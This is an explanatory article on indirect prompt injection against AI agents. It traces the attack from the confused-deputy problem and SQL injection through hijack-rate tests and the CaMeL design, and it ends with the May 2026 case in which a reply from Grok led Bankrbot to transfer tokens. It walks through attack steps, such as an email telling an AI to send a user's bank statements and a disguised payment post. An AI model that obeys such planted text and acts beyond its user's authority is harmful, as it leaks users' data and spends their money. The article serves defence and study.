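# What a hijacked AI agent can do: moving money, acting with a user's rights, and carrying poisoned memory forward

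## How an AI agent is hijacked and what sets the size of the damage

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending mail or paying a bill. The model itself only produces text. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as "read the inbox" or "send this message", that runs when the model's output names it. People use agents to answer mail, shop, write software and manage company databases, and in most of this work the agent has to read text that strangers wrote.

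Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content the agent reads during its work, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it against Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools. Text that these applications retrieved could change how they worked and whether they called other software.

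A model can be hijacked because it takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. In a chatbot without tools, the result is a wrong or slanted answer. An agent also acts on what it reads, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists the additional results: unintended actions, suppressed or falsified information, and exposure of any sensitive material in the agent's context.

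### From a stranger's email to an action

Suppose a user connects a mailbox to an AI assistant and asks it to summarize the overnight mail. An otherwise ordinary message from a stranger contains a passage instructing any AI system that reads it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the stranger. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) warns customers about nearly the same case, except that the user asks for replies to the emails instead of a summary.

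The software around the model first combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools into the model's input. The model then outputs a call to the mail-reading tool. The software runs that call with an access token, a digital key the user granted when connecting the mailbox, and adds the messages to the model's input. The stranger's passage is now in the same text as the user's request.

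Usually the model goes on to write the summary. If the injection works, it instead outputs a search for bank statements, then a call to the mail-sending tool with the stranger's address. The software checks the call's format and the token. Both are valid, so the mail server receives a proper request from the user's own account and sends the statements, without the attacker having stolen a password or broken into a computer.

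The agent acted with delegated authority, the rights a user or company had lent it through logins, tokens or keys. It did the work in one session, a single conversation or task after which the software discards the working text. Many agents also have agent memory, information they store in one session and read back in later ones, so a false entry made that morning could return weeks later. The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach or change once one component is compromised. Here it covers the whole mailbox, everyone the account can write to, and any other service the user had connected to the assistant.

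The user had asked for a summary, which requires only read access. If the token had allowed reading but not sending, the same injection could still have spoiled the summary, but the mail-sending tool would have failed. An authorization check, ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses an action before it runs, could also have stopped the message. OpenAI similarly advises users to grant only the access a task needs, read confirmation requests carefully, and avoid very broad orders such as telling an agent to go through the mail and do whatever is necessary.

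### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this kind of failure its name decades before language models. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. The statistics file was in SYSX too, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory.

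Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. A compiler that refused file names in other directories would get in the way of useful work. A ban on SYSX would shut out people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a ban on the billing file alone would need revising whenever someone added another sensitive file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers granted the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the person running it and the licence, and could not state which one it was using for a particular write.

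Tymshare first fixed the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities instead. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

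A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate rights for a person who lacks those rights. The mail assistant largely fits this description because it used the user's rights over the mailbox for a stranger, but two differences favour the attacker. Hardy's user could supply only a file name, while the sender of an email can describe a whole task. Also, a compiler with capabilities has fixed code that ties each capability to one kind of output, whereas a language model selects among its tools based on the text it receives, including the attacker's.

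David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Designers can reduce the risk but should not expect to remove it, so David C advises planning for the worst damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This upper bound is useful because a company can work it out from a list of tools and permissions, without knowing how often injections succeed.

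David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, which is almost nothing in someone else's mailbox. The rule would have protected the bank statements, but it would also prevent much of what people buy these assistants to do, since answering a stranger's email means reading it and then using the owner's account.

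### Five questions for every case

Published cases involve cryptocurrency wallets, bank accounts, mailboxes, code repositories and chatbots' memories. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What rights did the agent hold? The answer should include any limit enforced outside the model, such as a spending cap or a read-only token. A limit that exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions is weaker, because an injection competes with exactly those instructions.
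2. How many people or systems could one injection reach? An email to one person reaches one mailbox. A popular web page or a widely used piece of software may reach every agent that processes it.
3. Could anyone undo the effect? A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a bank may reverse a card payment. Nobody can make a recipient forget a document.
4. Did it last beyond the session? Stored memories can carry an attack forward. So can saved approvals and changed settings, even after someone has deleted the original email or page.
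5. Who noticed, and how? An alarm, an attentive user, an outside researcher and the attacker's own announcement imply very different delays, and very different odds that similar cases have gone unseen.

None of the five covers how easily the model followed the injected instructions. Public incidents can't show this, because the injection has already worked and nobody knows how many earlier attempts failed. The success rate has to come from experiments in which researchers count both failures and successes.

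### A simple estimate of loss

The answers can go into a rough formula:

Expected loss = exposures × chance of hijack × loss per hijack × share not recovered

An exposure is one occasion when an agent reads the hostile text. The chance of hijack is the fraction of exposures in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, and the loss per hijack is the average loss across those exposures. The last term is the fraction of the lost money that refunds, reversals and repairs do not recover.

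All the numbers in the following example are invented. Shopping agents read a hostile product page 2,000,000 times before the site removes it. They resist in 999 cases out of 1,000, so the chance of hijack is 0.001. Each hijack costs the user $150, and banks and merchants return 40 percent of the money, which leaves a share of 0.6:

2,000,000 × 0.001 × $150 × 0.6 = $180,000

The maker of these agents could truthfully advertise 99.9 percent resistance to the attack, and there would still be 2,000 hijacks. If the maker then cut the hijack rate by 90 percent while exposures grew tenfold, the expected loss would not change.

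Each of the five questions affects part of this product. Rights largely determine the loss per hijack, and reach determines the number of exposures. Whether anyone can undo the effect determines the share of the loss that is not recovered. Persistence adds exposures, because an agent that consults a false memory in thirty later tasks meets the hostile text thirty more times. Slow detection also adds exposures, because the text stays in place longer.

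The formula gives an average, which can mislead when many agents are likely to be hijacked together. In the example, 2,000,000 independent trials, each with a 0.001 chance of a hijack, would almost always produce close to 2,000 hijacks, with a standard deviation of about 45. But many of these agents may run on the same model and read the same words. In the extreme case, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none are hijacked and a 0.1 percent chance that all two million are, although the expected number is still 2,000. Real populations of agents presumably lie somewhere between these cases, so a long period without hijacks is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for unrelated accidents.

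The loss per hijack also varies widely. One hijacked agent with write access to a company's main database can cause more loss than thousands that can each spend $150. Some harm has no natural price. A leaked medical letter, for example, can't be made private again, so the share not recovered is one.

### How many people use agents that can buy and send

In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection, but expected them to put considerable effort into it. Personal agents with access to email and payments became a mass-market product the following autumn.

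Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. It can browse the web, send email and book travel. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, according to the company's earnings call (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200, and Meta had to arrange higher credit limits with the payment company Stripe in the first week. Not everyone who sets up an agent relies on it. Some weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

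OpenAI first offered its competing agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $100 a month. It opened them to its $20 plan on December 2, 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They are also on by default for its large business customers (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Neither source gives the number of Dots users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole, which indicates only how many people Dots could reach.

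A Dot can hold a wide set of rights. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions a connected inbox, saved website logins, a cloud computer that keeps working between chats and, for US subscribers, a checkout service. OpenAI limits these rights. The user approves every purchase, and the payment service keeps the card details from the agent. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts and rules that users can set themselves.

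According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a consumer guide based on OpenAI's help pages, the user has to take over from the agent, called a Dot, for a money transfer or a password change. But a website login needs approval only once, and the Dot then stays signed in until the login expires. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Users can review the steps a Dot took in each task, but they cannot view or delete its individual memories, so someone who suspects that a hostile page planted a false memory has no direct way to look for it.

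## Classic web injection: what it cost and why its cure does not carry over

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. Classic web injection also includes cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In all three, an outsider gets a website or a browser to act with someone else's rights, much as the stranger's email did with the mail assistant. Web developers eventually found a dependable cure for each, but those cures rely on boundaries that ordinary software can enforce, and a language model has no such boundary inside it.

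### SQL injection

Most websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website has a box where customers type an order number. The website's code takes a command that a programmer wrote, inserts whatever the customer typed, and passes the combined text to the database. Nothing in that text marks where the programmer's part ends and the customer's part begins, so a customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change what the command does.

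The database runs the altered command with the website's rights, which usually cover every customer's records. David C explains that an attacker can use one ordinary-looking field to extract or modify the entire database, and in some cases to run code as the database server.

The theft at Heartland Payment Systems, a US company that processed card payments for shops and restaurants, went beyond the database. The thieves used SQL injection on a web page to get into the corporate network, then worked their way to the payment systems and installed software that copied card data as it passed through. It was the largest card theft known at the time. The web page had no access to the card data, so a list of the page's rights would have badly understated the damage an attacker could do through it.

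The cure is the parameterised query. The programmer writes a command with a marked gap for the order number, and the program sends the customer's text to the database separately. The database takes the command's structure from the programmer's part alone and treats the customer's text only as a value to look up, so nobody has to judge whether the text is hostile. If a customer types SQL instead of an order number, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

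Developers were slow to adopt parameterised queries. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the risk. After a decade of breaches, software makers introduced safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites, though it still happens elsewhere. In 2023 a criminal group called Clop used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a product for transferring large files, to take data from many of the organizations that used it. A parameterised query protects only the code that uses it, so a single omission in a popular product exposes all its customers.

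### Cross-site scripting

Web pages can contain scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs automatically. In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts a script into a legitimate site's page, and the browser runs it as if the site had written it.

Reflected scripting uses pages that repeat part of a visitor's request, such as a search page that shows the search words above the results. The attacker makes a link with a script in place of the search words, and the script runs only for people who open that link. Stored scripting reaches more people because the site saves the attacker's text and sends it to everyone who visits later. Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, give the example of a site that lets users post comments. A script in one comment would run with all the site's privileges in the browser of every user who opened the page. It could send requests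 to any page on the site and read the site's cookies, the small pieces of data that identify a logged-in user.

In October 2005 Samy Kamkar put such a script in his profile on the social network MySpace. When other members viewed the profile, the script made them add Kamkar as a friend and copied itself into their profiles, where it ran for their visitors too. If each infected profile infected two more every hour (an invented rate), one infected profile would lead to more than half a million in twelve hours. MySpace had to take the site offline within a day of the script's release.

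The Samy worm didn't need anyone's password. Each victim's browser made the changes while the victim was logged in, so MySpace treated them as the victim's own. The harm was mild because Kamkar had chosen a mild action. With AI agents, too, an attacker can act with the user's rights, and text the attacker stored can keep working after the attacker has left, for instance when a hostile entry in an agent's memory affects later tasks.

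MySpace already filtered scripts out of profiles, but Kamkar found a form that the filter missed. Output encoding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognizing every variation of hostile text. Before displaying any user's text, the site replaces every character that has a special meaning in the page's code with a harmless equivalent. The browser then displays a script as text instead of running it. Many tools for building websites now encode text this way by default.

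### Cross-site request forgery

When someone logs in to a bank's website, the browser receives a cookie and attaches it to every later request to the bank, even if a page on another site triggered the request. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send the bank an order, and the bank carries it out because the cookie is valid.

Zeller and Felten traced the problem to the login, which shows the bank that a request came from a certain user's browser but not that the user wanted it. They mention that some people call these attacks "Confused Deputy attacks", and the browser fits Hardy's description because it holds the user's rights and uses them for a page that has none.

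The two Princeton researchers looked at about ten popular websites and described serious flaws in four of them: ING Direct, YouTube, MetaFilter and the *New York Times*. ING Direct was then the fourth-largest savings bank in the United States, with 4.1 million customers and more than $62 billion in assets. If a logged-in customer visited a hostile page, the page could have made the browser open a new account in the customer's name, move savings into it, add the attacker as a payee and send the money. Encrypting the connection did not prevent this, because the requests came from the customer's own browser.

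The 4.1 million figure is the bank's total number of customers, not the number who lost money, because researchers were reporting a flaw rather than a theft. In *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, Zeller (2008) believed it was the first known flaw of its kind that allowed transfers out of a financial institution. All four sites had repaired their flaws by October 1, 2008. The *New York Times* had known since September 2007 about its flaw, which let other sites learn a reader's email address.

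Thefts by this method would have been hard to count. According to an archived encyclopedia entry, *Cross-site request forgery*, the attack dates to 2001, but few cases were well documented as of 2007. The entry also notes that a site's logs may contain no evidence, because the forged request comes from the user's own internet address. An agent's misuse of a mailbox can be just as hard to notice.

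Zeller and Felten thought that making users re-enter their password for every request would in principle remove the danger but would make websites miserable to use. Sites adopted request tokens instead. The bank's server puts an unpredictable value into its own transfer form and rejects any transfer that arrives without it. A hostile page can make the browser send a request, but the browser's same-origin policy prevents that page from reading the bank's response, so the attacker can't learn the value.

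This policy also limited what a forged request could achieve. The attacker could send the bank an order but could not see the balance, and had to prepare every step in advance. A hijacked agent can read the user's account and choose its next action based on what it finds. People usually use an agent because it can read one service and act on another.

Request tokens don't help against this. An agent that uses a bank's website on someone's behalf loads the real transfer form and submits it with the real token. The token shows that the request came from the bank's form, but the bank can't tell whether the account's owner or a stranger's web page prompted the agent to fill it in.

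### The next-token argument

Many people with web security experience assumed that prompt injection was a new version of SQL injection. David C had met enough of them to publish a warning through the National Cyber Security Centre on December 8, 2025. The two attacks are similar in that both pass off data as an instruction. For example, a recruiter's software might ask a model to score a CV and paste the CV below the request. A candidate could then hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, much as the shop's customer hid an instruction in the order number.

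A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can specify which is which. A language model, however, processes all its input the same way, reading it as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicting the token most likely to follow. Developers can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too, so they influence the prediction without restricting it.

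The model has no separate channel for values, so it has no equivalent of a parameterised query. Output encoding also fails. It works on web pages because only certain characters can start a script, but an instruction to a model can consist entirely of ordinary words. Filters for known phrases work no better than MySpace's did, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.

David C describes three kinds of research on the problem: detecting injections, training models to give real instructions priority, and marking data more clearly. All three try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't have. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure, as SQL injection does, and companies should be wary of any product whose maker promises to stop it. If an organization can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the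 wrong tool.

A hijacked agent can do only as much damage as its tools allow. For SQL injection, the limit is what the website's database account can do, plus anything the attacker can reach from there, as at Heartland. An agent may start with access to a mailbox, a calendar, a browser and several saved logins. David C also recommends recording the agent's tool calls, including the failed ones. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failures can be an early warning.

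The history of SQL injection also worries David C. Developers are building language models into most kinds of software, as they once did with databases, and a similar wave of breaches could follow. The earlier wave ended when common tools began applying a cure by default. If prompt injection has no such cure, it is unclear what would end the next one.

The argument shows that no guarantee exists inside the model, but not how often a model will fail. A model with no built-in distinction between instructions and data might still learn to treat them differently almost every time, and that could be enough for a low-stakes task. Developers have also tried to build the missing boundary into the software around the model.

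### How far training has lowered hijack rates

The hijack rate has fallen sharply in about a year. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, followed a strong injection 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt. Attackers succeeded in 33.6 percent of cases when given ten attempts and in 63 percent when given 100 (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). Some competing models did much worse, with rates up to 92 percent.

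The figures for autumn 2026 come largely from a newer test by the security firm Gray Swan. The company holds public contests in which people try to hijack leading models, and it keeps the attacks that work on many models. In each of the test's 37 scenarios, a successful attack causes irreversible harm such as stolen data, deleted files or an unwanted payment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives an attack success rate of 0.1 percent for one attempt, 0.7 percent for ten and 1.0 percent for fifteen. Among the other companies' models in that comparison, the best had a rate of 9.2 percent after fifteen attempts, and most had rates between 24 and 53 percent.

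OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. On nearly the same set of attacks, the rate after fifteen attempts was 8.5 percent for Astra, the model that runs Dots, down from 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which means failures fell by a factor of about eighteen.

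OpenAI credits the improvement to adversarial training, in which an automated attacker produces injections and the model learns to ignore them while still finishing the user's task. In another experiment, researchers gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the board to make it tempting. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52 percent of samples, and Astra never did.

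The Anthropic and OpenAI results can't be ranked exactly. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defences against injection, but with other filters that sent 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. It tested Astra with safeguards on. The attack sets also differed slightly, at 1,804 and 1,810 attacks. Still, OpenAI reported more in September than in the spring, when, as VentureBeat noted, it published a single injection score and nothing on repeated attempts. The September figures also predate the Claude successor that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

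Some observers have concluded that prompt injection is close to solved, at least in places, but low attack success rates clearly depend on which attacks are in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios when the agent ran on Claude Opus 5. It also reported a 2.0 percent attack success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's test. In September, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8 percent. A change in the filters may account for part of the difference.

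Failure rates also depend on what the agent does. Fable 5.1's remaining failures on Gray Swan's test were mostly in computer use, where an agent operates a screen as a person would. Its failure rate there was 4.1 percent after fifteen attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for coding and 0.0 percent when the agent called tools directly. The weakness in computer use was far more serious in February, when, according to VentureBeat, attackers with 200 attempts got through to Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6 percent of cases, and in 57.1 percent even with safeguards. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

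Testing against a fixed list of attacks favours the defender, because real attackers can change their text when it fails. So Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Some runs included probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injection before the model acts on it.

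| Model (with extended reasoning) | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

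Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate on the fixed list but nearly the highest here. It is also the most capable of the four models, so greater general ability doesn't automatically make a model more resistant to injection.

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in the other nine every attempt failed. If each attempt had an equal 9.26 percent chance, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly produce a success in all 40. The number of attempts matters less than whether the attacker has found a task and a wording that work together, because the attacker can then reuse the text. Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarizes it.

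Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive because Shade trained on the test scenarios, while real attackers generally don't know the details of the agent they are attacking and risk discovery with every failed attempt. The results from the 31 scenarios therefore don't predict what will happen to customers. They do show that an agent that resists nearly all known attacks can still fail often against an attacker who adapts. Researchers have repeatedly found that adaptive attackers can defeat defences that looked strong when first published.

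Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt, 0.1 percent, is the same rate that produced 2,000 hijacks in two million attempts in the earlier example of the shopping agents. The real number would probably be lower, because shoppers would not normally meet attacks as strong as those in Gray Swan's collection. But a correct parameterised query never fails, however many attempts are made. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described an earlier success rate of 1 percent as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Training has made attacks on agents much less likely to work, but the risk still depends on the number of attempts.

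### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from the data

CaMeL is an attempt to build the missing boundary outside the model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. David C lists it among the first major works on limiting prompt injection through system design. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and the idea is close to the capabilities Hardy favoured for the compiler.

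Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the meeting time in Priya's latest email and add it to the calendar. An ordinary agent would read the email and then choose its next step. CaMeL divides the work:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch Priya's latest email, extract the time, create a calendar entry.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the time. It has no tools.
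3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a record to each piece of data showing where the data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against rules written in code. One rule might allow the assistant to send a document only to people who already have access to it.

If Priya's email contained an instruction to forward bank statements, only the second model would read it, and that model can't forward anything. The instruction also couldn't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before the interpreter fetched the email. The program is like the programmer's command in a parameterised query, and the email can fill only the gap left for it.

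This answers part of the next-token argument. Both of CaMeL's models can be fooled as easily as any other, and the email may well mislead the second. The protection comes from the interpreter, which doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack. David C's advice also favors safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what a system can do over trying to keep all hostile text away from the model. Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach. According to PYMNTS, it also controls how information moves through an agent to block indirect injection deterministically.

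CaMeL can't prevent false data from entering where the program legitimately needs data. If the email gives the wrong meeting time, the assistant will enter the wrong time. The consequences are worse if the user has asked it to pay an invoice that contains a criminal's account number, because the program then runs as planned and pays the criminal unless a rule restricts the recipient. Payment checks that run outside the model, such as a list of approved payees, deal with this case more directly.

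The separation also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks according to VentureBeat, and it completed somewhat fewer of them than an agent without the protection. Part of the reason is that some requests can't be turned into a program until someone has read the data. For example, a user may ask an assistant to do whatever is on the to-do list in a colleague's email. The planning model can't see the list, so it can't write the steps, and letting the assistant take its steps from the email would remove the separation.

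Someone must also write the rules and keep them up to date. Strict rules interrupt harmless work with requests for approval, much as a password prompt on every click would have done on the web in 2008, while loose rules let more attacks through. The approach suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request, such as adding a meeting to a calendar or looking up an order. It works far less well when the user tells the assistant to deal with the overnight mail, because the user is asking it to let the messages determine what it does.

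## The Grok and Bankr token transfer of May 2026

On May 4, 2026, a payment agent called Bankrbot sent a stranger three billion cryptocurrency tokens, worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The tokens came from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankrbot acted on a public reply that Grok had posted on the social network X. By most accounts, the attack consisted of a gift to Grok's wallet and a post addressed to Grok. The stranger did not steal a key or break any blockchain software.

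### A wallet without an owner

Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences, including in public posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok answers people from its own X account, so Bankr created a wallet for that account too.

The money came from a token that Grok had named. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that in March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a token for launch through Bankr, and Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB. Part of every trade in DRB went to Grok's wallet, which soon took in more than $200,000 and later more than $500,000. Grok's suggestions led to 16 more tokens. Bankr then made its bot ignore Grok, and its developer said Grok was not designed to manage a wallet responsibly.

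Delegated authority usually has an owner who can limit it or take it back. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that no one at xAI administered this wallet, and Bankr's team said it did not hold the keys. Yet Bankr's software could get a valid signature for the wallet when Grok's account posted an order, so in practice a chatbot that answers strangers controlled the money.

### From a public reply to a payment

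The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership token, which unlocked the agent's full transfer functions, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* also reports that the token widened the wallet's rights, but describes it as only part of the explanation.

The attacker then sent Grok a post containing a disguised payment instruction. Grok replied publicly with the instruction in plain English and tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's controller and transferred the three billion DRB on Base, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

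Bankrbot itself announced the transfer on X, so detection was immediate. It still came too late to stop the payment.

0xDeployer said that 80 percent of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. At BeInCrypto's valuation of about $174,000, the remaining 20 percent was worth about $35,000. Some reports called that remainder an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the whole affair theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80 percent only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details, which would mean the recovery depended on the attacker's failure to stay anonymous.

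According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankrbot contained a fixed block on Grok's replies, meant to stop one language model from passing an injection to another. The block should have prevented the transfer, but Bankr's developers left it out when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stricter one. A routine test that sent Bankrbot an order from Grok's account, and failed if any money moved, would have exposed the omission before release.

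### Where text became authority to spend

Grok didn't need a payment tool to transfer the tokens. Its post worked as a payment order only because Bankrbot accepted posts from Grok's account as instructions for Grok's wallet. Bankrbot could check which account a reply came from, but not whether the payment request came from the account's holder or from a stranger Grok was answering. ING Direct had the same problem with its login cookies in 2008.

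Chatbots routinely put puzzles into plain English, and Grok's reply would have been harmless if no payment agent had been reading it. Bankr described something more like a hijack, in which a prompt injection got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. The attacker's post is gone, so it is hard to tell whether Grok followed an instruction or merely translated one. Training a model to resist injections helps if it was following an instruction, but may not help if it was translating, because the model is then doing what a user openly asked for.

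The reported gift is just as troubling, because it apparently let an outsider increase what Grok's account could do with money the outsider had no right to. Under the capability system that Hardy favoured, people can give a program only rights they already have. A membership that anyone can send should not change the recipient's spending rights until the recipient, or someone responsible for the wallet, has agreed.

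Under the rule that Willison and Bista discussed, Bankrbot would have given Grok's reply no authority, because the stranger who prompted it had none. The lost block had roughly the same effect for one account. Applying the rule to every account is harder, because Bankrbot would need to know what each post was responding to and whether the account's holder had written it.

Newer models may be less likely to make the original mistake. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline simulations and ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. None of the five repeated the transfer that Grok relayed, although Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, did. The study didn't test Grok, and the number of runs was small. For an incident that none of the five repeated, the true failure rate could still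 be as high as about 20 percent with 15 runs, or about 11 percent with 30.

### Limits that would have reduced the loss

Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* describes default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Taking $174,000 at that rate would require 348 days, and someone would probably notice the theft on the first day. It is unclear whether these defaults existed on May 4, but no such limit stopped the transfer. The daily limit is needed too, because an agent could otherwise make many permitted payments in a row.

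A list of permitted recipients would have prevented the loss if the attacker's address was not on it and Grok's account could not add it. Bankr offers such a list, with a waiting period, but leaves it off by default. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that a check on recipient and amount gives the same result no matter how someone persuaded the agent.

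*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) illustrates this with a small experiment in which two Claude models each operated a cryptocurrency wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained indirect injections. The models resisted most of the injections, but both proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service they had found in documentation. A recipient list blocked it. When the researchers scripted the same payment and asked a language model to judge it, the judge approved it. The agents had information showing that they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than they would be in normal use.

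Separate confirmation would also have worked, but only if a person had to give it. A request sent to Grok's account would have gone to the same chatbot that had just posted the order. CryptoSlate recommends that the assistant prepare a draft and that a different part of the wallet approve it. However, it is unclear who would have approved payments from Grok's wallet. A wallet with nobody to approve payments should arguably have been able to receive money but not send it.

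Wang and colleagues also tested defences on their rebuilt incidents, which include deleted files and leaked data as well as payments. Across the five models, harm still occurred in 26 of 730 sessions with checks such as spending caps and recipient lists in place. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the checks, harm returned in 98 of 352 sessions, mainly because the checks looked for an action in one form and the attacks used another. A payment to a fixed address is harder to vary in this way than a computer command, which a model can write in many ways.

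No harm occurred in 135 sessions with confirmation by a simulated user. However, the simulated user never got tired or careless, and the researchers didn't try to adapt an attack to it. One of the models, GPT-5.6-luna, also finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation, 7 of 27 compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

### Why a signed transfer is hard to reverse

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. Each wallet has an address, which works like an account number, and a private key, which is needed to produce the wallet's digital signatures. To move tokens, the wallet's software signs a message that names the recipient and the amount. The computers check that the signature belongs to the address and that the wallet holds enough tokens, then add the transfer to the ledger.

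The network doesn't check why a wallet signed a transfer. The signature on the DRB transfer was genuine, so the network accepted it. Once the ledger has assigned tokens to a new address, only a signature from that address's key can send them back. A bank can sometimes recall a payment or may have to refund an unauthorized one, but a network like Base has nobody to handle complaints. Cancelling the entry would require the people who run the network to agree to change the shared record, which is very rare.

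Selling the tokens makes recovery even harder. The buyers may have had no part in the theft, and the attacker now holds a different asset, perhaps on another network. The public ledger helps investigators trace the money, but CryptoSlate notes that recovering it then depends on the other parties to the transactions, public pressure or the police.

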